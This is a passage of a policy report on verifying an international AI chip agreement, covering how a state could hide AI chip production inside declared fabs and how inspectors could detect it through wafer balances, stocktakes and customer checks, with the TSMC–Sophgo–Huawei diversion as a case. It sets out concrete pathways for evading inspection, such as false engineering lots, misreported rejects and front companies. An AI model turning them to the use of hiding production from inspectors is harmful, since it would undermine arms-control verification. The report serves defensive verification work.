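# Detecting Undeclared Chip Production Inside Declared Fabs

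## What inspectors would have to confirm in a declared chip fab

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on discs of silicon. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train and run their largest models on specialised processors from a small number of fabs, and several groups have proposed international agreements that would cap or track these processors. Such an agreement would define an AI chip as any processor above some threshold of performance or design. Each member state would report its fabs, their equipment and their output, and a reported fab is called a declared fab.

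A state could still cheat in a declared fab by leaving some production out of its reports or by reporting it as something else. Either would be an undeclared run. Unlike a secret factory, a declared fab is in a known location, so the inspectors' task is to determine what it produces.

### From blank wafer to AI chip

Production begins with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon less than a millimetre thick and, in modern fabs, 300 mm across. Each blank wafer released into the production line counts as one wafer start. Wafers travel in lots, usually of 25. Each lot has a single identifier and a sealed carrier that robots move from machine to machine.

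The machines build up the chip in layers by repeating a cycle. One machine lays a thin film over the wafer and another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography scanner then shines light through a mask, a plate that bears the pattern of one layer, and prints that pattern across the wafer one rectangle at a time. (The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV, which bounces off the mask instead.) A developer washes away part of the resist, an etching machine cuts into the film wherever the resist no longer covers it, and the cycle starts again for the next layer. The early layers form transistors and the later ones form the wiring between them. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, called its mask set, and the wafer passes through many hundreds of steps over months. The wafer is called work in process until it leaves the line or is scrapped.

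A finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangular dies, each with one chip's worth of circuitry. Test machines touch fine needles to every die and record which ones work. The yield is the share that work well enough to use. A saw or laser then cuts the wafer apart, and a packaging plant mounts each good die on a base with electrical contacts. For most AI chips, the plant also places stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast memory that comes from other factories, beside the die. Much of this later work happens away from the fab. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early proposal for policing AI training through its hardware, Shavit (2023) noted that the plants that do it are less concentrated than the fabs.

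Inspectors inside a fab would therefore see no finished AI chips at all. They would see closed carriers full of half-built wafers.

### Why phone chips and AI chips share a line

A fab can use the machines in the cycle above to make many different products. It develops a process, a long recipe of films, exposures and etches that yields transistors of a certain size, and can run many designs through it. The industry's division of labour encourages this. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), a paper on chip security, explains that most design companies no longer own advanced fabs. They draw a digital layout and send it to a foundry, a fab that manufactures for hire. To switch from a phone processor to an AI processor, the foundry's staff load a different mask set and use a somewhat different version of the recipe, with the same scanner, etchers and clean air.

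*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In the notes to the draft, MIRI accepts that some of the same processes produce both AI chips and smartphone chips, but argues that the chips themselves are easy to tell apart because AI chips have large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. This is true of finished chips but helps less inside the fab, because the memory is added only at packaging. An inspector looking at a wafer could see only the size of the dies and the layout of their circuits, and would have to open the carrier and examine something the customer may regard as a trade secret.

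### The claim, and its harder half

Suppose a state reports that over three months a fab started 60,000 wafers, that 15,000 of them carried certain AI chip designs, and that these yielded a stated number of working dies. To accept the report, inspectors have to confirm that the fab made the chips as reported and that it made nothing else.

The first task is to confirm that the reported lots match the operator's declaration. Inspectors choose some of these lots, compare the dies with the declared design, count them and follow them to the packaging plant. Both honest and cheating operators will help with this, because inspectors need only what the operator is willing to show.

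The second task is to confirm that the fab made no undeclared chips, which a cheating operator would hide. Even if inspectors verify a thousand declared lots, there could be another that they weren't shown. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, list this "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the basic difficulties of checking any AI agreement. In a fab, inspectors could rule out a hidden batch of a given size only indirectly, by showing that the known wafers, machine hours and shipments are inconsistent with one.

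What inspectors would have to confirm depends on the rule they are checking. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests that inspections might verify that a fab makes no more than a maximum number of chips, or that it makes only authorised designs. Inspectors would need a trustworthy total to check the first rule, and confidence that the fab never ran any other design to check the second. The paper rates the readiness of fab inspection as "medium", meaning that it would take significant effort to put into practice, and rates verifying that a fab has shut down as "high". The difference makes sense because any sign of work in a closed fab is suspicious, whereas such signs are normal in a running one.

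### Who has proposed checking it

Proposals to monitor chip production lines have appeared in the literature since at least 2023, usually as one item in a much longer list. Shavit thought it might be relatively straightforward to count the world's cutting-edge AI chips this way, for instance with continuous video of key machines, because fewer than two dozen plants at the time could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or below. Wafers would then move to cutting and packaging under a chain of custody, and the last holder would be responsible for any that went missing. The small number of plants makes monitoring affordable, but it doesn't affect how hard it is to inspect each one.

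The most specific treatment is an appendix to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, on how states might cheat on a hypothetical agreement to account for their AI chips and the machines that make them. Two of the scenarios involve declared fabs. In the first, a state reports its machines truthfully but understates what they produce. To detect this, Baker suggested instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on purchases of materials, and continuous monitoring of the fab's perimeter and gates. In the second, a state puts undeclared machines in a declared fab. Here Baker kept the checks on purchases and gates, and added searches for the machines and comparisons of the building with its declared plans to expose secret rooms. The appendix lists these measures in short bullet points and doesn't estimate how much production each would catch.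 Baker also said the scheme was meant to show that methods with precedents in nuclear arms control could handle most of the verification, and was not a policy suggestion.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) briefly describes three checks inspectors could make in a fab. They could note whether the site has EUV scanners, and so what kind of chip it can make; estimate its maximum output from floor area or the number of lithography machines; and examine a sample of chips, perhaps midway through production, for required hardware features. Only the second check concerns quantity, and it sets a loose limit on AI chips in a mixed fab, because machines that could print 20,000 wafers of phone chips could print about as many wafers of AI chips. The presence of EUV scanners has also become a less certain guide to what a fab can make. According to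 the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Chinese chipmakers led by SMIC, the country's largest foundry, have been acquiring an older generation of scanners and using them for more advanced work. On evasion, Wasil and colleagues offered one line in a table, which says that a state might conceal unauthorised manufacturing capabilities but does not mention the misuse of declared ones.

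*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers fab inspections in a table entry headed "Physical inspection of fabs". Inspectors would check that a plant builds the agreed controls into its chips, has the capacity it claims and does no unauthorised production or distribution. The entry lists human inspectors, cameras and interviews with employees as methods, and a note adds inventory audits. Confirming that there is no unauthorised production requires proving a negative, and the entry doesn't explain further how inspectors would do that.

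Article VI of MIRI's draft treaty would have a technical body monitor every plant that makes or might make AI chips. Monitoring would start at fabrication and continue through testing, packaging and assembly, so that each new chip is monitored until it is installed in a declared data centre. Production of AI chips would stop wherever monitoring is not feasible. The governing council could also limit total annual output. But the draft leaves the definition of an AI chip production facility, and the monitoring methods themselves, to an annex that does not yet exist.

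Later surveys have not filled the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found some form of chip production tracking in six of them, but fab inspections in only three. They judged that tracking every chip from fabrication onwards, with a halt at any fab where tracking fails, would be technically sufficient. This assumes that inspectors would know when tracking had failed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more optimistic, and rates physical inspection of data centres, fabs and chip stores together as "currently deployable", though labour-intensive. It bases this partly on the high readiness rating that Barnett and colleagues gave to data centre inspections, but they rated fab inspections a grade lower. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) does focus on fabrication,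 but it examines whether a chip's hardware is trustworthy, not how many chips the fab made.

No international inspection regime exists for chip fabs. Governments have instead asked foundries to watch their customers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes a US rule that required foundries to vet more carefully the firms whose designs they manufacture, and cites the diversion to Huawei of chips made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. Such a rule guards against customers who deceive the fab, but in an undeclared run the deception would come from the fab or the state behind it.

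### How much hidden output is too much

No inspection can prove that a fab made no extra chips, so an agreement needs a detection goal that specifies how many hidden chips inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses goals of this form for uranium and plutonium, but nobody has negotiated one for chips.

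A reasonable starting point is for inspectors to be able to detect undeclared production of 10,000 working AI dies over three months. This number is based on how large a data centre has to be before it can be reliably detected. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at data centres of about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 chips as powerful as NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI processor. Scher and colleagues also think intelligence services can probably find data centres down to about that size, but say it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000 chips. If inspectors miss fewer than 10,000 chips at the fab, there may be no dependable way to find them later.

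Ten thousand chips would also be enough to complete a banned training run quickly. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform that many. If the hidden dies matched the H100 and lost no performance when working together, 10,000 of them would take a little over a day.

The following figures for a hypothetical reference fab make the arithmetic concrete and show how such a quantity would look from inside a factory.

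| Feature of the reference fab | Value |
|---|---|
| Wafer starts | 20,000 a month |
| Wafer starts declared as AI chips | 5,000 a month |
| Time from start to finish | 3 months |
| Area of one AI die | 800 mm² |
| Candidate AI dies on a 300 mm wafer | 64 |
| Yield of AI dies | about 49% |
| Good AI dies per wafer | about 31.4 |

The wafer's area would hold 88 dies of 800 mm² if they could tile a circle, but the curved edge wastes about 24 of them, which leaves 64. (A phone processor of 100 mm² would fit about 640 times.) At a yield of about 49%, a wafer gives 64 × 0.49, or roughly 31.4, good dies. The hidden batch therefore needs

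10,000 ÷ 31.4 ≈ 318 wafers,

which fill 13 lots of 25, the last one only partly. Over the same three months the fab starts 60,000 wafers in 2,400 lots. The undeclared run is about 0.5% of what goes through the building. Against the declared AI production alone, some 470,000 good dies in the period, it comes to about 2%.

The result depends on the assumptions. At half the yield, a cheater needs twice as many wafers, so a run is harder to hide in a fab with low yield. If a finished processor uses two dies, as some recent ones do, the same 13 lots make only 5,000 processors. The choice of detection goal matters far more than yield or the number of dies per processor. MIRI's draft would forbid anyone to keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, and a single wafer from the reference fab has nearly enough good dies for two clusters of 16. To guarantee that limit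 at the fab, inspectors would have to find one wafer in 60,000.

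## How undeclared chips could be made in a declared fab

An operator has to falsify something to get 318 undeclared wafers through the reference fab. Baker considered two methods, understating output and installing undeclared machines. But an operator who truthfully reports every wafer and machine can still lie about which chips a wafer carried, how many of its dies worked or who bought them, and each lie leaves different evidence.

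### False entries for wafers and dies

In the simplest method, the operator starts 13 more lots than it declares and runs them alongside the rest. The undeclared wafers need the same hundreds of steps as any others, so they take up time on the scanners and etchers, use resist and gases, and sit in carriers on the line for three months. The fab also has to buy the blank wafers, so inspectors could compare its purchases with declared starts. They could also pick carriers on the line at random and ask for the declared lot that matches each one. The carrier check would be harder to defeat, because the operator can buy blank wafers through another company but has to keep the undeclared lots on the line while it makes them.

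It could, however, declare the 13 lots falsely, for example as phone processors when they carry AI dies. The wafer count and purchases would then be correct. But each wafer would carry 64 large dies instead of about 640 small ones, and the scanners would need an AI chip's mask set to print them. The phone company would also never receive the roughly 200,000 dies, before defects, that the 318 wafers should have carried. Inspectors could examine wafers from randomly chosen lots, or ask customers what they received.

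Some designers may not need to lie about a chip, because they can design it to fall outside the definition of a controlled chip. In an April 2026 report, the US House Select Committee on China warned that a Chinese designer could keep a chip just under the transistor limit in US rules, leave out HBM, and still exceed the performance that export controls allow. If an international agreement had a similar gap, making such a chip would not count as undeclared production. Inspectors would find that the wafer matched the declared design, and only a better threshold would solve the problem.

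Every fab also runs wafers it does not intend to sell. Engineers use them to tune recipes, check machines after maintenance and try out new designs, and often stop them halfway or throw them away. An operator could hide production lots by recording them as engineering lots. If the reference fab used 3% of its starts for engineering, it would run 1,800 engineering wafers in three months, and the hidden 318 would be less than a fifth of them. Some genuine engineering lots go through the whole recipe because customers want samples of a new chip, but it would be odd for lot after lot of the same finished design to pass testing and leave for a packaging plant. An agreement could require the operator to state a purpose for each engineering lot, and inspectors could watch staff store or destroy the wafers afterwards.

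Finally, the operator can report every wafer and design correctly but lie about the test results. This needs no extra wafers, masks or machine time. If the reference fab listed 10,000 working AI dies as defective, its reported yield would fall by only about one percentage point. But the operator would have trouble showing inspectors 10,000 defective dies. Inspectors could count and retest the rejects before anyone destroys them, and compare the test machines' original output with the reported totals. Many wafers leave a fab uncut, so inspectors may have to do this count at the packaging plant. The operator could also falsely report entire wafers as broken or scrapped, and inspectors would again ask to see the remains.

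### Hidden machines and hidden customers

Inspectors can estimate a fab's maximum output from its list of machines, but the estimate would be too low if the list left out a scanner. A secret room with a full production line would need its own clean air, chemicals and power, so a cheater would more likely hide only the machines that limit output and use the declared line for everything else. The undeclared wafers would then still pass through the declared cleanroom. Hidden machines also need pipes, cables, deliveries and visits from service engineers, which inspectors could look for. Inspectors could also compare the building with its plans and the machines with their suppliers' sales records.

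An operator can also add capacity by upgrading the machines it already has. The House Select Committee cites a *Financial Times* report from December 2025 that Chinese fabs had used parts from the secondary market and outside engineers to upgrade older scanners made by the Dutch company ASML, improving them enough to sustain production of 7-nanometre chips. An inventory of models and serial numbers would miss such upgrades, so inspectors would have to record each machine's configuration and check it again later.

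The remaining method is for the real buyer to order chips through a front company. The fab makes exactly what the order specifies and ships it to that company, so there is nothing to find in the cleanroom. The relevant evidence is who owns the company, where it sends the dies, and whether it sells anything that could use so many.

| Pathway | Is the declared number of wafers true? | Trace | Check |
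|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported starts | No | Extra blank wafers, materials and machine time; carriers with no declared lot | Compare purchases with starts; match carriers on the line to declared lots |
| Mislabelled product | Yes | AI dies and AI mask sets in lots declared as something else; a shortfall of the declared product | Examine wafers from random lots; compare masks with declared designs; ask customers what arrived |
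| False engineering wafers | Yes | "Engineering" lots that finish the recipe, pass testing and leave the site | Require a stated purpose for each lot; witness storage or destruction |
| False rejects | Yes | Too few defective dies or scrapped wafers; test data that differ from the reports | Count and retest rejects; compare original test data with reported yield |
| Undeclared tools or rooms | No | Unexplained pipes, cables, deliveries and service visits; upgraded machines | Compare the site with its plans and with suppliers' records; record each machine's configuration |
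| Hidden customer | Yes | A customer with no products to explain its orders; its dies inside another firm's products | Investigate owners; follow dies to the final user; take finished products apart |

In four of the six pathways, the declared number of wafers is true, so even a perfect count would not expose the cheating. An operator could also combine methods, such as running wafers through a hidden scanner and recording them as engineering lots. Inspectors would therefore need several checks at once. Ilhan and colleagues similarly found that no single countermeasure gives enough protection against tampering with chip hardware. Checking what leaves the site would help with nearly every pathway, because the dies have to leave either without a shipping record or under a wrong description, unless the false entry is the customer.

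### Who controls the records

The value of these checks depends on who is cheating. A fab's managers might deceive their own state, perhaps by selling extra dies to a buyer that the state has banned. The state would then want to catch them. It could give inspectors customs filings, tax returns and electricity bills that the company did not write, and protect an employee who reported the extra lots. The managers would have to keep their false declaration consistent with these records while hiding the extra work from most of their staff.

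A state that colludes with its fab controls all of those records. It can have the fab, the customs office and the power company report matching figures, so agreement between them proves little. Employees have nobody they can safely tell. The state also decides when inspectors may enter and who accompanies them. US officials already face similar restrictions when they check on chipmaking machines sold to China. According to a congressional letter quoted by the House Select Committee, these visits require advance permission from the Chinese authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange, and are escorted by security personnel. With that much warning, an operator could easily move 13 carriers of wafers to a storeroom.

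At least one state has planned to cheat at a nuclear site under inspection. Baker recounts that Iraq, after the backlash to its invasion of Kuwait, planned to divert uranium from a reactor under IAEA safeguards. It dropped the plan only because the US-led coalition's bombing had accidentally destroyed equipment Iraq needed to turn the uranium into a weapon.

Inspectors who suspect a state need evidence that the state does not produce. They can take their own measurements and samples, obtain finished chips abroad, and question the foreign companies that supply the fab. Baker describes how Syria told the IAEA that certain material was for shielded radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Inspectors would have fewer such documents for a fab that buys its machines and materials at home. The House Select Committee reports that Chinese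 chipmakers are already moving domestic etching, deposition and cleaning machines onto their more advanced lines.

Finding undeclared chips would not by itself show who was responsible. Baker thinks attribution is plausibly manageable, because each violation would point to a particular facility, its owner and its host state, where investigators could start. But a guilty state could blame the fab's managers, and 13 unexplained lots would not show which was to blame. The other parties would probably have to judge by what the state did next, such as whether it let inspectors question the managers and read the original records.

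### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

In the clearest real case of hidden production at an advanced foundry, the public evidence suggests that a customer deceived the fab. TSMC had made chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology company. After the United States tightened its export controls in 2020, TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei on 15 September, according to its annual report for 2022. Some other Chinese companies could still order advanced chips.

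One of them was Sophgo, which heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* describes as a designer of AI chips for tasks such as video analysis, with apparent links to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines. Bitmain depends on TSMC's advanced processes, so it would be surprising, according to the article, if Sophgo had risked that relationship for Huawei. An order from such a company for AI dies would not have looked strange.

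In a letter to the US Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on China (2026) says that in 2023 and 2024 Sophgo ordered wafers as if they were for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an industry analysis, puts the value of these 7-nanometre wafers at about $500 million. Their dies became the main computing component of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors.

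Estimates of the number of dies differ. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes a CSIS report in which government officials estimated more than two million, all of which Huawei had by then. The House Select Committee's April report says nearly three million. The gap between them is almost a hundred times the detection goal of 10,000 dies, although TSMC's records presumably give an exact number. At 31.4 good dies per wafer, the reference fab would need about 64,000 to 96,000 wafers to make that many, which is more than a year of its declared AI chip production.

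The diversion came to light in 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, earlier reports had attributed the chip to SMIC. Accounts differ on what prompted TSMC to act. The Japan Times (2024), citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, reports that TechInsights informed TSMC before publishing its findings, and that TSMC then notified the Commerce Department. According to Li's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*, TSMC says it alerted the authorities promptly after receiving a suspicious order for a chip that resembled the Huawei processor. Both accounts may be true, and in either case the warning came after TSMC had been making the dies for many months.

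TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo said it had no direct business links with Huawei, and sent TSMC a report meant to show that it had not taken part in any diversion. But a year later, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer 910C. Huawei was probably drawing on its stock, so inspectors who discover a diversion late may stop the supply without recovering the chips.

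The Commerce Department began an investigation, and in January 2025 it issued the foundry due-diligence rule to close the gap that Sophgo had used. Whether TSMC will be penalised is still unsettled. SemiAnalysis wrote in April 2025 that TSMC was being fined $1 billion, but the House Select Committee's letter of August 2026 still called that penalty "potential". TSMC says in its annual report for 2025 that it has been cooperating with the authorities' requests for information since October 2024. The United States has tightened its rules again, and since 19 November 2026 TSMC has had to presume that advanced chips for affected Chinese customers fall under US controls. It has told staff to halt those customers' orders at 16 nanometres and below unless they obtain US licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

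Inspectors who counted wafers at TSMC would have found nothing wrong. Nothing in the public account suggests that the fab started more wafers than it recorded or sent them to anyone but the customer on the order. The false entry in its records was the customer's name. The customer may also have lied about the chip. The House Select Committee's letter says that front companies could deceive a foundry about both a chip's specifications and its final user. TSMC's annual report acknowledges that a foundry has limited knowledge of where its chips end up and may be unable to independently verify the features that make a chip subject to export controls. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reports that, under the November rules, fabs can no longer judge a design's performance by the customer's specifications.

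Someone could have caught the scheme earlier by asking what Sophgo was doing with so many dies. A company that buys two or three million of them should either have products on the market that contain them or hold them in stock. TSMC's new guidance moves towards this kind of check. According to The Straits Times, it requires closer scrutiny of a customer's parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries abroad. Inspectors under an international agreement could make the same checks only if the agreement gave them access to customers and packaging plants as well as the fab.

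## Counting wafers in, in process and out

A wafer count would not have exposed Sophgo, but it is the obvious check on an operator that starts more wafers than it reports. The published proposals say little about how to do one, and Baker's accounts of chips and machines leave out the wafers in between. The method itself is ordinary stock accounting. Every wafer that was on the line at the start of a period, or entered it during the period, must by the end be finished, scrapped or still on the line. The wafer balance puts this as a sum:

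opening work in process + wafer starts − finished wafers − scrapped wafers − closing work in process = unexplained difference

On the reference fab, over three months and with an assumed 2% of wafers scrapped, the sum looks like this.

| Entry | Wafers | Where inspectors could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening work in process | 59,400 | Stocktake of the line on the first day |
| Plus wafer starts | 60,000 | The point where staff release blank wafers into the line |
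| Minus finished wafers | 58,800 | The finished-wafer store, after electrical testing |
| Minus scrapped wafers | 1,200 | The scrap store |
| Minus closing work in process | 59,400 | Stocktake of the line on the last day |
| Unexplained difference | 0 | |

An operator that hides 318 wafers will leave them out of every row, so its books will still balance. Inspectors can detect the omission only if they measure at least one row themselves. If they count the line on the last day and find 59,718 wafers, the difference is −318, so the line holds wafers that the operator never declared starting. A positive difference would mean that wafers went in and never came out.

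The hidden wafers might, however, leave the building before the stocktake. The line would then match the books, and the difference would return to zero. Inspectors would therefore also want a balance for the store of blank wafers: opening stock, plus deliveries, minus blanks issued, minus closing stock. If 318 blanks left that store without a declared start, they would stay missing from its balance permanently. An operator can get round this by bringing in blanks that never pass through the store, so neither balance can replace the other.

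The two exits, for finished wafers and for scrap, need their own rules. An article on the engineering site EmbeddedRelated explains that chipmakers often keep tested wafers in a "die bank", which may be in the fab, at the packaging plant or with a third party. Inspectors would want to count the wafers in one place before the wafers are dispersed. Baker suggests that data centres and storage sites might have to hold AI chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, so that an operator cannot claim that the chips inspectors ask for have just left. The same rule would suit finished wafers and scrap.

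Scrap is the easier exit to abuse because broken wafers are hard to count, but they can be weighed. A whole 300 mm wafer, which is about 0.775 mm thick, weighs about 128 grams, so an operator that claims to have broken 318 should have roughly 41 kilograms of fragments. A careful cheater would make up the weight with cheap test wafers, so inspectors would also check the fragments for wafer identifiers and remains of the declared circuit pattern.

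### A stocktake on a moving line

A fab runs day and night, and halting the whole line to count wafers would ruin some of them. IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2018), an industry planning document, notes that some steps must follow others within a set time for the product to be good enough.

Fortunately, wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting in front of machines, according to EmbeddedRelated. ITRS's *Factory Integration* (2005), part of an earlier industry roadmap, set targets for the transport system of a fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month. The system should handle about 5,000 carrier moves an hour at peak and deliver a carrier in about five minutes on average. The reference fab is half that size and has about 2,400 full carriers on the line. At 2,500 moves an hour, each carrier would move about once an hour, and about 200 would be in transit at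 any moment.

A stocktake could use this movement to count wafers as they pass the storage racks. Before inspectors say where they will begin, the operator would give them a list of every wafer on the line and its position at an agreed moment. For the next day, the fab would start no new wafers and ship none, so the set of wafers inside would stay fixed while the machines kept working. Readers at the racks would record the identifier of each wafer as its carrier passed, so a wafer that passed twice would count only once. Inspectors would then look for the wafers that had not been recorded, such as those in long furnace runs or on hold for an engineer. Any wafer they could not match to the list, and any listed wafer they could not find, would go into the unexplained difference. The fab would postpone about 660 wafer starts, which it could make up later.

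Inspectors have to count wafers, not carriers. The 2005 roadmap expected fabs with many products to put several lots in one carrier and to run many lots of only 1 to 10 wafers. Extra wafers could therefore travel in partly filled carriers that belong on the line. Carrier ID readers detect only the carriers that pass them, so someone would still have to walk along the racks to find any that never move.

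The timing of stocktakes matters more than their precision. Fabs let some lots, called "hot lots", go ahead of others at each machine. The 2005 roadmap's targets were 1.6 days per mask layer for an ordinary lot, 0.62 for a hot lot and 0.33 for a "super hot" lot of about five wafers, for which staff hold machines free in advance. If the reference fab had the same ratios, a hot lot would take about 35 days instead of three months, and a super hot lot about 19. An operator that knew the dates of quarterly stocktakes could start 13 hidden lots as hot lots just after one stocktake and have them out of the building well before the next. The 13 would be about 0.5% of all lots, which would not look unusual because the roadmap assumed that about 5% were hot. Inspectors would need to come at short notice or leave the readers running all the time.

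The first stocktake could miss partly processed wafers that a state had hidden beforehand. Some companies keep a "wafer bank" of such wafers, which they finish when an order arrives. EmbeddedRelated quotes Pericom, a maker of simpler chips, as saying in 2013 that it could turn them into various products in as little as five weeks. A state that expected an agreement could build up a bank of half-made AI wafers, store them off the line and leave them out of its opening declaration. Every later balance would start from that false figure and would show a surplus only if the wafers came back onto the line and inspectors happened to count them there.

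### What Little's law can check

Before inspectors count anything, they can test whether the operator's figures are consistent. Little's law, a result from the study of queues, says that the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they enter multiplied by the average time they stay. FabTime's *Cycle Time Management Newsletter* (2000), written for fab managers, explains it with trains. If one train a week leaves San Francisco and each takes three weeks to reach New York, there will be three trains on the route. For the reference fab, the law gives

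20,000 wafers a month × 3 months = 60,000 wafers.

This assumes that every wafer goes all the way through. Scrapped wafers leave early, so the time in the formula has to be an average that includes them. If 2% of wafers are scrapped, on average halfway through, the average stay is 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 1.5 = 2.97 months, and the line should hold 59,400 wafers, as in the balance above. The correction for scrap is almost twice as large as the hidden run.

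Inspectors can use the law to catch a large lie quickly. If the operator declares 20,000 starts a month and a three-month cycle, but the line holds 80,000 wafers, then either the fab is starting about 26,700 a month or wafers are taking four months. The operator would have to explain which. FabTime repeats a story, which it calls probably highly exaggerated, about a fab that judged its managers by the number of wafers they started. In the story, staff eventually found a large number of blank wafers above the ceiling tiles that had been recorded as started. In such a fab, the recorded starts would imply far more wafers on the line than were actually there.

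Little's law is much too coarse to find 318 wafers, however. They would add about 0.5% to the stock on the line, and so would an increase of half a day in the average cycle time. Outsiders don't know cycle times nearly that well. EmbeddedRelated gives a range of one to two days per mask layer, and quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's 2021 estimate of 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. An error of one week would change the estimated stock at the reference fab by about 4,600 wafers. Even with the operator's own exact records, the estimate would not perfectly match the count on a given day, because the law holds for long-run averages, and a fab departs from them when it speeds up, slows down or fills a wafer bank.

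### Test wafers and other gaps in the count

Wafers can be counted more exactly than uranium because they are separate objects with identifiers. A uranium plant has to weigh and sample its material, which always leaves small measurement errors. A fab's wafer balance should be exactly zero. If it isn't, somebody has lost a wafer, found one or put one in the wrong category.

The largest category that can be miscounted is wafers that will never become products. Chen and Lee, in *Pull system for control and dummy wafers* (2003), describe two main kinds. Control wafers, also called test or monitor wafers, go through a machine so that engineers can measure properties such as stray particles, film thickness or etch speed. Dummy wafers fill empty places in a furnace so that heat spreads evenly. Staff clean and reuse both kinds several times. When a wafer is no longer clean enough for one task, they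 downgrade it to a less demanding one, and most control wafers end up as dummies.

The published figures for how many of these wafers a fab uses are old and vary widely. The 2005 ITRS roadmap set a target for new non-product wafers of less than 14% of production starts that year, falling to less than 9% from 2014. These were industry goals, not measurements. Chen and Lee cite earlier research that found that fabs started between 0.1 and 3 test wafers for every product wafer. They add that a fab producing 30,000 wafers a month may have 30,000 or more control and dummy wafers in circulation.

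Even the lowest of these figures is large compared with a hidden run. At 9% of production starts, the reference fab would bring in 1,800 new test wafers a month. Over three months that is 5,400, or 17 times the 318 wafers inspectors are looking for. If its stock of test wafers equaled a month's output, as in Chen and Lee's example, the fab would have about 20,000 on site, none of which would appear in the balance of product wafers.

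Fabs have also kept much looser records of test wafers than of products. Semiconductor Digest's *ISMI targets non-product wafer reduction* (2008), by two members of an industry manufacturing group, says that modern fabs moved product wafers automatically and tracked many of them individually, but handled non-product wafers by hand "with only minimal tracking". The practice may have improved since, but IEEE's 2018 roadmap still listed better tracing of individual wafers among the industry's challenges. *Optimising Life Cycle of Test Wafers* (Cheng, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a student project with the memory maker Micron that found a surplus of more than 30,000 test wafers, even after allowing for a 20% buffer. Technicians were spending over four hours a day searching a database by hand to work out which wafers they could downgrade to which uses. A company with a surplus that large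 would not quickly notice that 318 test wafers were missing.

An operator could order 318 extra blanks as test wafers, record them as used in machine checks and put them into production. Non-product wafers are almost the same quality as production wafers, according to Semiconductor Digest. The blank store's records would still balance, because every blank would have a stated use. Suppliers' figures might not help either. The industry association SEMI counts new test wafers together with product wafers in its shipment statistics, and an older market release in Semiconductor Digest left out reclaimed wafers, which an outside firm has stripped and polished for reuse. Inspectors would need records of each supplier's deliveries to the fab, and the reclaim firm's records of the wafers it received and returned.

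The 2008 article proposed a remedy, with the aim of saving money on silicon. Each test wafer would keep one identifier for its whole life, the same software would track test and product wafers, and the reclaim firm would engrave the old number again after polishing it off. This system would also let inspectors keep a single account of all the silicon in the building, in which every move between categories must be recorded. The fab would then have to explain any wafer that had a test identifier but carried finished processors.

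Other gaps are smaller and come mostly from bookkeeping. Engineers may split a lot to try two versions of a step, which gives some of the wafers a new lot number. The count is then too high if the records also keep those wafers under the old number, or temporarily too low if they drop the old number before creating the new one. Counting by wafer identifier avoids both errors. Engineering lots belong in the balance from the start, and an engineer who stops one halfway has to move its wafers to the scrap store or the test-wafer account. Rework, in which staff strip off a badly printed layer of resist and print it again, does not change the balance, because the same wafer goes through the scanner twice.

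### Small differences that recur

In practice, an honest fab's wafer counts might not balance exactly, so inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to investigate. They would also have to consider a cheater who takes a few wafers at a time and hopes that each loss will pass for a clerical error.

Suppose poor records of test wafers make an honest fab's blank-store balance wrong by a random amount each month. The errors average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 wafers. That figure is illustrative, and is a little under 3% of the 1,800 new test wafers the reference fab might use in a month. Now suppose a cheater takes 106 blanks a month, or 318 in three months.

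Inspectors could check each month separately and raise an alarm if more than 150 wafers (three standard deviations) are missing. An honest fab would trigger a false alarm about once in 62 years. But the cheater's average loss of 106 wafers a month is below the limit, and inspectors would have only a 47% chance of catching it at least once in the three months. Lowering the limit to 100 wafers would raise that chance to 91%, but an honest fab would then trigger a false alarm about every 3.7 years. Across 20 declared fabs, that would mean a false alarm about every two months.

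Adding the months together improves this trade-off. Over three months the thefts total 318 wafers. The random errors partly cancel, so their standard deviation grows only by a factor of the square root of three, from 50 to about 87.

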